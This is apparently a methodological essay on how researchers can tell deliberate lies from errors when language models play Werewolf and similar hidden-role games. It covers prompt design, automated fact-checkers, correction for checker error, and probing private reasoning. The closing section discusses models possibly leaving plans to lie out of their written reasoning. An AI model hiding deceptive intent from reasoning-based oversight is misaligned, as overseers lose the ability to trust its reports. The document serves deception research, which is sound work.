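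The opposite mistake is to read a slip as a bluff. Experienced players do sometimes reveal themselves on purpose. Under the rules that Wu and colleagues used, a werewolf may "commit suicide" during the discussion, which reveals its role and ends the day before a vote. In their human games, 17.3% of werewolves left the game this way. A judge who knows such tactics might take P2's confession for reverse psychology and record it as sophisticated deception. Asking the model to explain itself may make the mistake worse, because it can invent a strategy afterwards, as one of Du and Zhang's players may have done when asked about its silence.

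### Telling an accident from a deliberate reveal

A researcher should look at the model's raw output before asking what a player intended. If the program published text that the model wrote as private reasoning, the leak is a technical fault and is not evidence of what the player meant to say.

If the speech is genuine, the private reasoning before it may contain a plan. In an example from Xu, Yu and colleagues, a werewolf notes that it is the last to speak and that nobody has claimed to be the seer. It decides to make the claim itself, and does. A deliberate confession should have similar preparation, whereas reasoning that plans to blend in points to an accident. (Private reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model said something, so it should not decide the matter alone.)

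When a player reveals its role, the researcher should ask whether doing so could have helped the player's side under the rules of that game, and whether the player later acts as if its role were still secret. A werewolf that confesses and then calls itself a loyal villager probably confessed by accident.

The researcher can also regenerate the turn containing the confession, perhaps twenty times, preferably keeping the private reasoning fixed at first and regenerating only the speech. If the reasoning contains no plan to confess and two of the twenty speeches include a confession, it is probably a slip that the model makes about one time in ten. If the model planned the confession, most of the speeches should contain it. Regenerating the reasoning as well shows whether the plan recurs. Frequency alone is weak evidence of a plan, because a model as prone to exposing itself as GPT-3.5 might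 repeat the same accident in most of its attempts.

Statement (d) shows why one check is not enough. P2 could help the werewolves by confessing and naming P4 as its partner. P1 has already claimed to be the seer and accused P4, so the witch P5 might believe them both and vote with them against P4, which would win the werewolves the game. However, P2 says that it *suspects* P4, and a werewolf already knows who its partner is. The sentence combines a werewolf's introduction with a villager's accusation, as one would expect if private reasoning had leaked into the speech. The statement is almost certainly an accident if P2's reasoning contains only a plan to support P1's accusation, P2 later insists it is a villager, and most regenerated speeches accuse P4 without a confession. P2's vote against P4 wouldn't help distinguish an accident from a deliberate lie, since P2 would vote that way in either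 case.

Now suppose that P3 announces on the same day that it is the seer and that P2 is a werewolf. The claim exposes P3 to attack, but if P3 stays silent, the others may vote out P4 and lose the game. If P3 mentions this danger in its reasoning, stands by the claim and votes against P2, the reveal is deliberate. Xu, Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a seer reveals its role, accuses a player and asks the doctor for protection. The doctor protects it, the seer survives the night, and the honest side wins.

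A seer can also reveal its role by accident. In another of their examples, the seer has nothing useful to report and reasons that it should not reveal its role too early, so it gives a vague speech. If that speech had begun "As the seer", the reveal would have been an accident. It might still have prompted the doctor to protect the seer, so a good result is not evidence that the player planned the reveal.

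## Designing the game so that fewer errors occur

Before the first game, a researcher can prevent many errors and accidental disclosures by changing what the players receive, how they answer and what the program does with a bad answer. Each change may also make the game easier, slower to run or less like Werewolf. The studies that use these changes seldom count errors before and after, so the argument for them depends partly on what seems to cause the errors.

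### Supplying the facts

The most direct change is to put a short, current record in every prompt, listing who is alive, who died and when, and who voted for whom. The program already holds this information, so the main drawback is a longer prompt. Each player should receive only what it is entitled to know. If the witch poisons someone and the moderator announces only the death, the record should list the death on night 2 but not its cause. Gao and colleagues enforce this in code by building a separate text for each player from the events that player may know about. No model can access the full game record.

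Xu and colleagues tested something similar by removing one part of their player at a time. Removing the important older messages produced the errors mentioned earlier, about deaths and revealed roles, but Xu and colleagues don't say how often. They also sampled 50 responses from the reduced versions and had a person judge whether each was reasonable. The full version gave a larger share of reasonable responses than any reduced one.

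This only weakly supports supplying a record. Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether they judged 50 responses per version or 50 in all, and even 50 per version would leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. They also counted counter-intuitive actions as "unreasonable" along with hallucinations, so a response could be marked unreasonable for a bold bluff as well as for forgetting a death. A model may also ignore the facts it receives. Two GLM-3 players wanted to keep watching a dead player even though their prompts listed the remaining players.

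Bailis and colleagues shuffle the names whenever a player has to choose someone, because Xu, Yu and colleagues had seen models favour the first or last option early in a game. Without the shuffle, a vote that looks planned may only reflect the name's position in the list.

Some useful facts, such as who has claimed to be the seer, appear only in the discussion. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024) describes an agent for five-player Werewolf that collects these facts. The game server supplies lists of the living and the dead, and an extra model call reads the conversation and writes out, in a fixed format, who intends to vote for whom and what each supposed seer reports. A summary like this must keep claims separate from facts. If Agent 5 says that Agent 2 is a werewolf, the summary should record that Agent 5 said so, because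 recording only "Agent 2 is a werewolf" could present a lie as fact.

Their program then checks the situation against 14 fixed rules and sometimes replaces the model's speech with a prepared sentence. For example, if a lone seer correctly exposes the player as the werewolf, the prepared sentence claims that the player is the real seer and the accuser is a fake. The unmodified model only denied the charge. Ten raters, mostly from the researchers' own laboratories, scored the replies for deceptiveness on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average over two test situations rose from 1.95 to 4.00. But a programmer wrote the prepared lie, so anyone studying how language models deceive would have to leave it out of the count.

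Even with these additions, Sato and colleagues found about one contradictory statement in every five games. They blame long conversations, in which a player's earlier words become hard to pick out from everyone else's. They give no matching figure for the model without the additions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also warn that fixed rules suit only simple games with few players.

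### A smaller game

Another way to reduce errors is to give the players less to remember. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) does this with Mini-Mafia, a game for one mafioso (the werewolf), one detective (the seer) and two villagers. The program fixes what happens at night: the mafioso kills a random villager, and the detective investigates the mafioso and learns its role. The three survivors discuss for two rounds, speaking in random order, and then vote without seeing one another's votes. The town wins if the vote goes against the mafioso, and otherwise the mafioso wins.

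The players vote after a single death, with no earlier vote and no choice of night action, so there is little to get wrong. Every mafioso also faces much the same problem, an opponent who knows the truth and may announce it. The games are short enough that Costa and Vicente could run 14,000 of them with ten models.

However, the design removes much of the deception found in full Werewolf. The mafioso has no partner to protect, doesn't choose its victim, and has to keep up its cover story for only one discussion. Costa and Vicente found that mafiosos almost always responded to the detective's accusation with a counter-accusation, so their results mostly concern one kind of lie.

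Errors still occur in the small game. In one game, printed for its comedy, the detective is Charlie, played by Mistral 7B, a small model. Charlie knows from his investigation that Bob is the mafioso, but says only that this seems likely, and refers to "Charlie and myself" as if they were two people. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, mistakes the odd phrase for evidence of deceit. It concludes that Charlie is distancing himself from his own identity and votes against him, and the mafioso wins.

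### Clear rules and a quiz

When researchers shrink a game, they also have to change the rules in the prompt to match. The Mini-Mafia prompt comes from a program for the full game. It says that the mafia must eliminate everyone else and that nights and days alternate until one side wins, although Mini-Mafia ends after one vote. It also advises detectives to choose carefully when to reveal their findings, so as not to become a target. That is good advice in a longer game, but it doesn't apply in Mini-Mafia because there is no second night.

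A detective that keeps quiet may therefore be acting sensibly on misleading instructions. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, making it the worst of the ten models in that role. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini received the same text and revealed its role in the first round 99.8% of the time. But a weaker model may follow bad advice that a stronger one recognizes as bad.

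Leaving the rules out does not solve the problem. Costa and Vicente also tried a 12-word prompt that says only that the player is playing Mafia and with whom. In one of these games, a detective was challenged about its late announcement and replied that an early claim would have made it a target for the mafia. The prompt did not mention this risk, so the idea must have come from what the model had learned about Mafia in training, though the detective may have made up the excuse when challenged. The models' deception scores under the short prompt correlated only moderately with their scores under the full one (0.5 ± 0.2), so the wording of the rules can affect which model looks like the best liar.

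It is safer to write the winning condition once and use the same words in the prompt, the program and the paper. For the invented game, it could read: "The werewolves win as soon as living werewolves equal all other living players in number. The program checks this after every death." The prompt should also include how ties are resolved and whether a death reveals the player's role. This takes only a little care, though a stated rule may still have no effect. Xu and colleagues tell players in the prompt that they can perceive nothing except text, yet their villager still found Player 1 quiet at night.

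A short quiz before the game shows whether the model can apply the rules. Questions about particular situations are better than ones that repeat the prompt's wording. One such question is, "Two werewolves and three other players are alive, and the vote removes one of the three. What happens next?" The right answer is that the werewolves win at once. A player that expects another night has misunderstood the rule that P4's sacrifice depended on in the earlier example.

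The researcher should fix the pass mark before seeing any results, since a mark chosen afterwards could easily be set to keep the convenient models in. With 20 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 15, a model that guesses will pass about 2% of the time. A model that understands most of the rules could also pass while getting the winning condition wrong, so correct answers to the questions on that condition should be required. The main drawback of a strict quiz is that it narrows the study. In Du and Zhang's quiz, a pass mark of 80% would have admitted GPT-4 and excluded GLM-3, the model behind most of their players.

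A player that passes a test before the game can still make mistakes during it. The witch in Xu and colleagues' example correctly noted that it was night and then announced a vote. Researchers can repeat some questions during the game, as long as they keep the answers out of the player's memory. Similarly, Bailis and colleagues ask all players after each speech how they would vote, then discard the answers to keep them from influencing the game.

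### Separate calls for reasoning and speech

Xu, Yu and colleagues proposed using separate calls for private reasoning and speech to prevent accidental disclosures. With two calls, the program can also separate private text from speech without searching for a marker, and the researcher can keep the reasoning fixed while regenerating the speech. However, each speech requires two calls instead of one.

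The researcher must also decide what the second call receives. If it receives all the reasoning, the werewolf's point of view is still in the prompt and may leak into the speech. If it receives only a plan, such as "claim to be a villager and accuse P4", a leak is less likely, but the speech may contradict details the plan left out. Two calls may also do little for a weak model, since GPT-3.5 hardly improved as a werewolf even when Wu and colleagues' Thinker supplied its claims.

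Costa and Vicente require a player to begin its reply with a message in quotation marks, and the player may add reasoning on a new line. The program publishes only the message, which keeps the reasoning out of the player's speech. But because the player writes the reasoning after the message, it may be a justification and is poor evidence of a plan.

### Rejecting illegal moves and keeping a log

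The program should refuse moves that the rules forbid, such as a villager's attempt to check someone's role, and log each refusal. Each log entry should include the model's original output, the player's role, the reason for the refusal and what the program did instead. The program must check only whether moves are legal, because correcting false speeches about deaths would remove the lies along with the errors.

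Replacing a player's invalid answers can mislead researchers if the program doesn't log the replacements. When a Mini-Mafia player answers in the wrong format, the program casts a random vote for it or tells the others that it remained silent. Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly as the villager 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Costa and Vicente treat this as a failure to detect lies, and the game with Charlie fits that view. But a model whose votes were often replaced would score about the same, and only a count of the replacements can rule out that explanation.

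Replacing failed answers can also favour one side. Gao and colleagues point out that when the witch's answer fails, the program may make her skip her turn, and the honest side loses the help of a potion, but when one werewolf's answer fails, another can still name a victim. Gao and colleagues' program records such events and can report them for each side.

It also has a clean-up step that removes or rejects speech containing leaked roles or private reasoning. In 200 games, no leak reached the other players. That protects the game, but a researcher who read only the published speeches would conclude that the models never leaked anything. Counting accidental disclosures requires the text from before the clean-up.

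### Matched games with and without the record

A supplied record can also help separate errors from lies. The researcher runs each game twice from the same starting conditions, once with the record in the prompts and once without it, and counts false statements about the facts the record covers. The record should reduce false statements made because a player has lost track of a death, for example, but should have less effect on lies, because a player who is lying already knows the fact. False statements that disappear when the record is supplied were therefore probably errors, and those that remain may be lies.

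Gao and colleagues offer a model for the pairing. They ran 200 games with their running estimates of who might be a werewolf and 200 without, using the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance events). With the estimates, the honest side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%, and the number of times the witch poisoned her own side fell from 22 to 4. They tested guesses about roles rather than a record of events, and they did not count false statements, but the same design would work for a record. The paired games should also use the same names and speaking order. In Mini-Mafia, mafiosos won 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall.

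The following counts are invented. Suppose that each side makes 1,000 statements about deaths and votes in each set of games.

| Side (invented counts) | False statements without the record | False statements with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf side | 120 | 70 |
| Honest side | 90 | 15 |

The large drop in honest players' false statements suggests that the players do read the record. Werewolves' false statements fall from 120 to 70, so a study that had counted all 120 as lies would probably have been wrong about roughly 50 of them. The other 70 need further checks, because honest players still made 15 false statements with the record in front of them, and werewolves can overlook it too.

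The figure of 50 is uncertain because the record can affect lies as well as errors. Perhaps 65 of the 120 were errors, and the record removed them all but also helped the werewolves tell 15 new lies, since a player with an accurate history can invent more convincing ones. Or perhaps only 40 were errors, and the werewolves also gave up 10 lies about votes because everyone could now check them. Both cases leave 70. To reduce this deterrent effect, the researcher can add a set of games in which only the speaker receives the record and knows that the others lack it, so that lying becomes no riskier. The record could still help the werewolves invent lies in these games.

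Extra text can also change behaviour in ways that have little to do with its content. When Gao and colleagues gave their estimates only to the werewolves, the honest side won 31.3% of games, compared with 25.3% when only the honest side received them. They can't explain this and suggest a control in which players receive shuffled estimates. A shuffled record of deaths would cause errors of its own, so a better control here is text of the same length that adds no facts about the game.

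Two games that start alike soon diverge, because one different speech changes all the later ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the winning side differed in 79 of the 200 pairs. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing single speeches. In statement (a) from the invented game, the werewolf P1 says that P6 was voted out, although P6 died on the first night. The researcher restores the game to the moment before P1 speaks and generates 20 speeches without the record and 20 with a record that only P1 receives. Suppose the claim appears in 9 of the 20 speeches without the record (these numbers are also invented). If it appears in none of the 20 with the record, it was probably an error. If it appears in 8 of them, P1 keeps making the claim with the correct fact in its prompt, and a lie becomes more likely.

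The test works only for facts that the record contains. To cover statement (e), that P4 said nothing yesterday, the record would have to list who spoke. The test can't help with statement (b), P1's claim to be the seer, because P1's prompt already gives its true role in both versions.

It is better to keep every game, mark the errors, and report the results with and without the affected games than to skip these precautions and discard every game that contains an error. Suppose that a weak model makes errors in 60 of its 100 games and a strong one in 5. After discarding those games, the study would compare the weak model's best 40 games with nearly all of the strong model's, and any overall figure would mostly describe the strong model. The discarded games would also tend to be the long ones, which offer more chances for a mistake, so the study would lose many of the games in which a werewolf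 kept up its cover story for several days.

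## Checking each statement against the game record

Checking each claim in a speech against the game record separately works best, because a model can correctly report a death, misreport a vote and guess someone's role in the same speech.

### From a speech to a verdict

The first step is to split each speech into single claims. "I am the seer and P4 is a werewolf" makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. A study that counts false speeches instead of false claims will make a talkative model look less accurate than a terse one, even if their individual claims are equally reliable. If a player makes three claims per speech and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, about 14% of its speeches will contain something false.

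The researcher then sets aside opinions, suspicions, questions and proposals, which the record can't contradict and which make up much of the talk. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, labelled 2,360 utterances by people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version with a single night, and most contained nothing to check. Some remarks need splitting again. "I don't trust P4, who changed its vote twice" is a suspicion, but the researcher can check the part about the votes. The researcher keeps the suspicions in a separate list, because a player can also be dishonest about whom it suspects.

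Each remaining claim must be tied to a time, since "P6 is alive" can be true on one day and false on the next. *CSP4SDG* (2025), which presents a system for inferring hidden roles from Avalon and Mafia logs, divides Avalon logs into one block per quest and Mafia logs into one block per day or night. The day and night blocks also suit Werewolf. If a word such as "earlier" could refer to either of two blocks, the claim should count as false only if it is false for both.

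The researcher can mark the claim true if the record confirms it, false if the record contradicts it, and uncheckable if the record doesn't settle it. A transcript is a poor substitute for the record. Kang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, the roles, night actions and votes and had it label utterances. Its labels matched human judgement on 96.6% of a sample. When they tested the same model on the same set of games with video and conversation but no record, it labelled 68.6% of the utterances correctly. Most of these correct labels were for neutral remarks, and the model correctly labelled only 26.0% of the utterances that were true or false.

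The record should also include everything the program told the players. In Du and Zhang's games, a player who mentioned the invented sheriff vote was repeating a false statement from the moderator.

### Whether the speaker could have known

A speaker can make a false claim without having had any way to know it was false. Suppose that on day 2 of the invented game, the witch, P5, says, "The werewolves attacked nobody last night." The werewolves had attacked P3, but P5 had heard only that nobody died and stated a guess as a fact.

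Kang and colleagues combine truth and knowledge in one label:

$$\text{label}(\varphi; K) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } K \models \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if } K \models \neg\varphi \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the claim, $K$ is what the speaker knows at that moment from its role, its night actions and what it has observed, and $\models$ means "implies". P5's claim would be neutral, because nothing P5 knew implied that it was true or false. That label is sensible for a study of deception, but it doesn't show that P5 was wrong. Recording truth and knowledge in separate columns keeps both.

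The label is also easy to misread as meaning that the speaker lied. The instructions in a closely related paper with the same main title, *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), describe a false statement as one that contradicts the speaker's known reality, "an active lie". But the researcher infers $K$ from what the speaker could have known, and the speaker may have forgotten some of it, so a villager who misremembers an announced death would count as a liar.

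Mistaking errors for lies may matter little in studies of people. In Kang and colleagues' recordings, 51.6% of experienced players' declarations of identity were false, compared with 18.9% of novices'. If most of these were mistakes, novices would probably have made more of them. Errors may matter more for language models that receive only part of the game history. For these models, the researcher should note whether the program ever gave the player the relevant fact and whether that fact was still in the prompt when the player spoke.

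Applied to the five statements from the invented game, the procedure gives seven parts:

| Part of the statement | Time | Verdict | Could the speaker have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) P1: P6 was voted out | Before day 2 | False, P6 died on night 1 | Yes, P1 helped to kill P6 |
| (b) P1: I am the seer | Whole game | False, P1 is a werewolf | Yes, from its own role |
| (b) P1: P4 is a werewolf | Whole game | False, P4 is the guard | Yes, P1 knows that P2 is its only partner |
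| (c) P5: P7 died in the night | Night 1 or 2 | False for both, the vote removed P7 on day 1 | Yes, P5 was there |
| (d) P2: I am a werewolf | Whole game | True | Yes, from its own role |
| (d) P2: I suspect P4 | Day 2 | Set aside as a suspicion | P2 knows that P4 is not a werewolf |
| (e) P1: P4 said nothing yesterday | Day 1 | False, P4 spoke | Yes, if P4's speech was still in the prompt |

Five parts are false, and four of them are P1's. P1's claim about P6 and P5's claim about P7 have the same entries in the last two columns, although P5 is on the honest side and has no obvious reason to lie about how a villager died. Nothing in (d) is false. P2's suspicion of P4 is dishonest, but this is clear only from the note about what P2 knows, so the list of suspicions is worth keeping.

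### A model as the checker

Checking claims by hand is slow, so some researchers have automated it. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) had a language model do the whole comparison. They studied Avalon, a hidden-role game in which four good players face two evil ones who know each other. In each round, the players choose a party to go on a quest, and the quest fails if any member secretly votes for failure. The good side wins after three successful quests, and the evil side wins after three failures. The researchers left out Avalon's special roles, so the good players had no secret identity to protect and little reason to lie.

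The checker is GPT-4.1. For each message, it receives the parties and results of earlier quests, the party under discussion, and a list of events so far. Its prompt requires it to pick out the factual claims, compare each one with this history, and flag the message as a hallucination if the history contradicts any of them. It must ignore opinions and strategy, and accept an ambiguous claim if some reasonable reading fits the history. It explains its verdict, which can be "uncertain", and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.

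In the printed example, Kira says in round 2 that the last round failed with Jane in the party. The party was actually Paul and Sam, so the checker flags the message. It ignores Kira's remark that Paul is a good choice because that is an opinion. At least one of Paul and Sam must have voted for failure, and Kira's mistake shifts the blame to Jane. If an evil player had sent the message, it would look like a deliberate attempt to frame her.

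The prompt is too lenient about the first quest. It instructs the checker not to extract claims about how players have behaved, because there are no earlier events to base them on. But any earlier behaviour that a player reports in the first round is invented, so the checker would skip some of the clearest errors, like those of the GLM-3 players who complained on day 1 about who had been silent "yesterday".

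Rahimirad and colleagues compared the checker with human labels on 100 messages. The two agreed on 95, and in the other five the checker raised four false alarms and missed one hallucination. Their 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate, 90.7% to 99.3%, is probably optimistic, because they had tried several prompts on these same messages and kept the one that did best. A second set of labelled messages would have given a fairer estimate.

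They then ran the checker on the good players' messages in 40 games for each of six versions. Three versions paired Llama 3.1 models of different sizes with a belief tracker, a separate program that uses parties, votes and quest results to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. The other three used DeepSeek-R1 or smaller models derived from it, without the tracker.

| Good-side player | Messages | Flagged | Rate |
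|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B with belief tracker | 1,121 | 103 | 9.19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with belief tracker | 1,137 | 193 | 16.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with belief tracker | 1,094 | 278 | 25.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 1,150 | 231 | 20.09% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 857 | 176 | 20.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 726 | 237 | 32.64% |

These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The smallest model in each family made the most errors, although the 70B and 671B versions of DeepSeek-R1 hardly differed. Rahimirad and colleagues credit the tracker with the lower rates among the Llama players. That may be right, but the two groups also use different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tracker's effect.

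### A fixed program as the checker

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to interpret what players say, and an ordinary program checks whether it is true. The game resembles Among Us, with one impostor and five crewmates who have tasks to do in ten rooms. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss what they have seen and vote. The game program logs every player's location at each step, called a tick.

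After a meeting, GPT-5.5 converts each utterance into claims of five types:

- *location*: a player was in a certain room, or followed a certain route
- *sighting*: the speaker saw another player in a room
- *activity*: a player was doing a task, travelling or waiting
- *accusation*: the speaker suspects another player
- *defence*: the speaker vouches for another player

Each claim comes with a time phrase, such as "at the start". The fixed program turns the phrase into a range of ticks, checks the log for that range and returns one of five verdicts. *True*, *false* and *unverifiable* have their ordinary meanings. *Wrong room* means the activity was right but the place was wrong, and *near miss* means a claim about a whole period, such as "I was there the whole time", was true only briefly. The program stores the evidence with each verdict, so a researcher can see why it marked a claim false.

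Yuan and colleagues check suspicions, which the Avalon checker discards. They record whether the accused player was the impostor and, separately, what the accusation was based on. In 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, 45.0% of accusations were based on something the accuser had observed, 43.4% followed an earlier mention of the same suspect in that meeting, and the remaining 11.5% had neither basis. A Werewolf study could sort accusations similarly, by whether the accuser had a seer's result, was following another player, or had neither basis. It would also need to cover other types of claims, such as those about deaths, votes, who spoke, roles and night actions, all of which can be checked against the game record.

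The system appears highly accurate in human validation. A person checked 200 random claims and found that the system had extracted and judged 199 of them correctly (99.5%). In a second test, a person listed all 223 claims in 20 random utterances, and GPT-5.5 had found 220 of them (98.7%).

They also ran a less reassuring test on 30 games in which GPT-5.5 had played every seat. They changed only the model that extracts claims, from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7.

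| Measure on the same 30 games | GPT-5.5 extracts | Claude Opus 4.7 extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Crewmates' location and sighting claims that were wrong | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Impostors' claims that were false | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| Accusations with neither basis | 10.9% | 9.5% |

Yuan and colleagues point out that the figures for accusations barely changed, but the rates of false claims changed a great deal, and a researcher who wants to count errors needs those rates. It is also hard to see how Claude could find 19% more claims if GPT-5.5 had missed only about 1%. Claude may have split claims more finely, or extracted some that the speakers didn't make. It may also have described the times differently, which would make the program check different ticks. Yuan and colleagues don't say which of these happened. Until someone finds out, a study of this kind should run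 two extractors, report both results, and have a person read the claims where the two results differ.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A checker that is right 95% of the time can still greatly overestimate a low hallucination rate. Suppose that 47 of 1,000 messages contain a hallucination, and that the checker catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 45 of the 47, along with about 48 of the 953 clean messages. The measured rate is then about 9%, nearly twice the true rate of 4.7%, and more than half of the flagged messages are false alarms.

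The correction needs two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of messages with a hallucination that the checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean messages that it leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the measured rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

$$\text{measured} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

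Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If both figures are 0.95, the 9.19% for Llama 3.1 405B becomes (0.0919 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 4.7%, and the 32.64% for DeepSeek-R1 8B becomes 30.7%. The correction nearly halves the lower rate but hardly changes the higher one, so the ratio between them grows from 3.6 to 6.6.

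The 0.95 is an assumption, because Rahimirad and colleagues report four false alarms and one miss but not how many of the 100 labelled messages contained a hallucination. Both sensitivity and specificity depend on that number.

| Messages with a hallucination among the 100 (assumed) | Sensitivity | Specificity | 9.19% becomes | 32.64% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.956 | 5.5% | 33.0% |
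| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.3% | 27.4% |

Across all six versions, the checker flagged 20% of messages. If the labelled messages were a random sample from these games, the most plausible number is near 20. But researchers often pick extra positive examples for such a test, and if half the labelled messages were positive, the best version would have made almost no errors.

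Even if the split were known, four false alarms among 80 clean messages would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 12%. At 9%, false alarms alone would account for nearly all of the 9.19%. Measuring a low error rate therefore requires many labelled clean messages, and 100 messages in total are too few.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise estimates both figures from messages that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the checker is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. It also warns that using one labelled set for several models assumes the checker is equally accurate on all of them. This assumption is doubtful in Werewolf, where werewolves may phrase things more vaguely than villagers, so a researcher should label messages from each model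 and from each side.

The labelled set and the measured rate must also use the same unit. The Avalon figures are for whole messages, so they can't correct a rate for single claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic checkers for systems that handle transactions, has a similar mismatch. It estimates that when a checker with low sensitivity reports faults in 10% of cases, the true rate may be 29% to 56%, but describes this as only a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity for types of fault and the fault rate for single turns.

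To show the uncertainty of a corrected rate, researchers can use the method in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same formula to reviews of scientific papers. The method draws a new random sample of papers 10,000 times, varies the sensitivity and specificity within their likely range each time, and takes the middle 95% of the corrected rates as the interval. For Werewolf, researchers would resample whole games, because players repeat one another's false claims and ten false statements in one game may all come from a single mistake.

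When the checker flags few messages, it may be simpler to reread them. It flagged only 103 messages from Llama 3.1 405B, and a person could read all of these and a random 200 of the 1,018 others. Suppose 50 of the 103 really contain a hallucination, and 2 of the 200 contain one that the checker missed (both numbers are invented). At that rate, the checker missed about 10 among all 1,018, so the estimate is 60 of 1,121 messages, or 5.4%. This method doesn't require an assumption about the checker's sensitivity or specificity.

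### Falsehood without intent, and deception without falsehood

Even a perfect checker could not tell which false statements were lies. In one of Yuan and colleagues' games, a crewmate says it saw Diana alive in the Security room and watched her leave, although she was already dead. In another example, the impostor says it passed Security and that Eve was alive there, but she was dead too. Both players ran on GPT-5.5, and the program marks both sightings false. The impostor was building an alibi and probably lied, while the crewmate had no reason to invent a sighting, but these judgements come from the players' situations, since the program shows only that both women were dead. A researcher would have to question the crewmate separately to learn whether it believed Diana was alive.

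Detective games can avoid part of this problem because their author can decide in advance what a suspect will lie about. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) argues that factual accuracy is not enough to judge a character who is supposed to lie. Its definition of a hallucination includes claims that the game's author did not write and that break the logic of the story. Werewolf players make up their lies as they go, so the researcher has no list of intended lies to compare with the transcript.

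True but misleading statements also pass the check. Suppose P2 says on day 2 of the invented game, "P3 has survived both nights, and nobody has explained why." P2 wants the others to conclude that the werewolves are sparing P3 because it is one of them. The check marks both claims true, although P2 attacked P3 the night before and knows that P3 is alive only because someone saved it.

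## Finding out what the speaker believed

According to the game record, P6 died on the first night, so P1's claim that P6 was voted out is false. Whether it is a lie depends on what P1 believed when it spoke. Researchers can investigate this in several ways, but each helps only if a liar and a mistaken player would give different results.

### Asking the player afterwards

The simplest way to find out what a speaker believed is to ask. When a werewolf has described itself as a villager, Xu and colleagues propose telling it that it is really a werewolf and asking why it said otherwise. They write that the werewolf is likely to answer that it is working with its teammate to eliminate the others and won't reveal its identity unless it has to. They call this "strong evidence" that some responses are not hallucinations.

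The player's answer is weak evidence of what it believed when it spoke, because the question includes the player's real role and its earlier statement, and assumes there was a reason for that statement. A model that had called itself a villager by mistake could easily work out why a werewolf might do so, especially since the game prompt warns players not to reveal their roles casually. The answer would therefore look much the same after a mistake as after a lie. Xu and colleagues also don't report how often werewolves answered this way, or how players explained statements that were clearly mistakes.

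They may still be right about their example, because a werewolf that claims to be a villager after its prompt has named its role has probably lied. But the prompt and the motive support that conclusion, and the player's explanation adds little.

A control would show how far to trust such explanations. The researcher could tell P5, the witch, that the players voted P7 out, and ask why it said that P7 died in the night. If P5 answers with a clever strategy, the question may be leading players to present honest mistakes as strategies. A stricter control asks a player to explain a statement it never made. If the player explains that too, its other explanations deserve little trust.

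Ren and colleagues used a better follow-up to check their MASK benchmark. After GPT-4o had responded under pressure to lie, they tried to take it out of its assigned persona and asked whether it had lied. The model could deny lying, so this question is more informative than asking for its motive. Excluding evasive responses, its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. The other answers may have differed because the model sometimes stayed in its persona. That could happen more often in Werewolf, where the model has played its role for several game days of discussion.

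Agarwal and colleagues also rely on the speakers' own reports of honesty. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models' beliefs in games with hidden information, calls this a weaker standard than logged facts. Logged facts are the better standard for deciding whether a statement is false, but they can't show whether the speaker knew it was false.

### Reading the private reasoning

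Private reasoning is useful because the model writes it before the speech. If P1 writes, "P6 died in the night, but I'll say the village voted P6 out," that is good evidence of a lie. If P1 instead writes, "The village voted out P6, so I should ask who started that vote," the mistake was there before the speech, which suggests an error.

The plan has to concern the false statement. Werewolves often write that they should blend in or mislead the village, because their role requires it, and they can write this as easily before a mistake about a death as before a lie about one. A researcher can learn little about what P1 believed about P6 from reasoning that never mentions P6.

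Written reasoning may also be a poor account of what produced the speech. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI systems, notes that some researchers treat the reasoning as a stand-in for a model's beliefs and intentions, but concludes from studies published in 2023 and 2025 that it is still uncertain whether the reasoning amounts to genuine intention. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study of how to detect statements a model believes are false, give two more reasons for caution. Developers have accidentally put pressure on written reasoning several times during training, and models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning. A model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to leave out a plan to lie.

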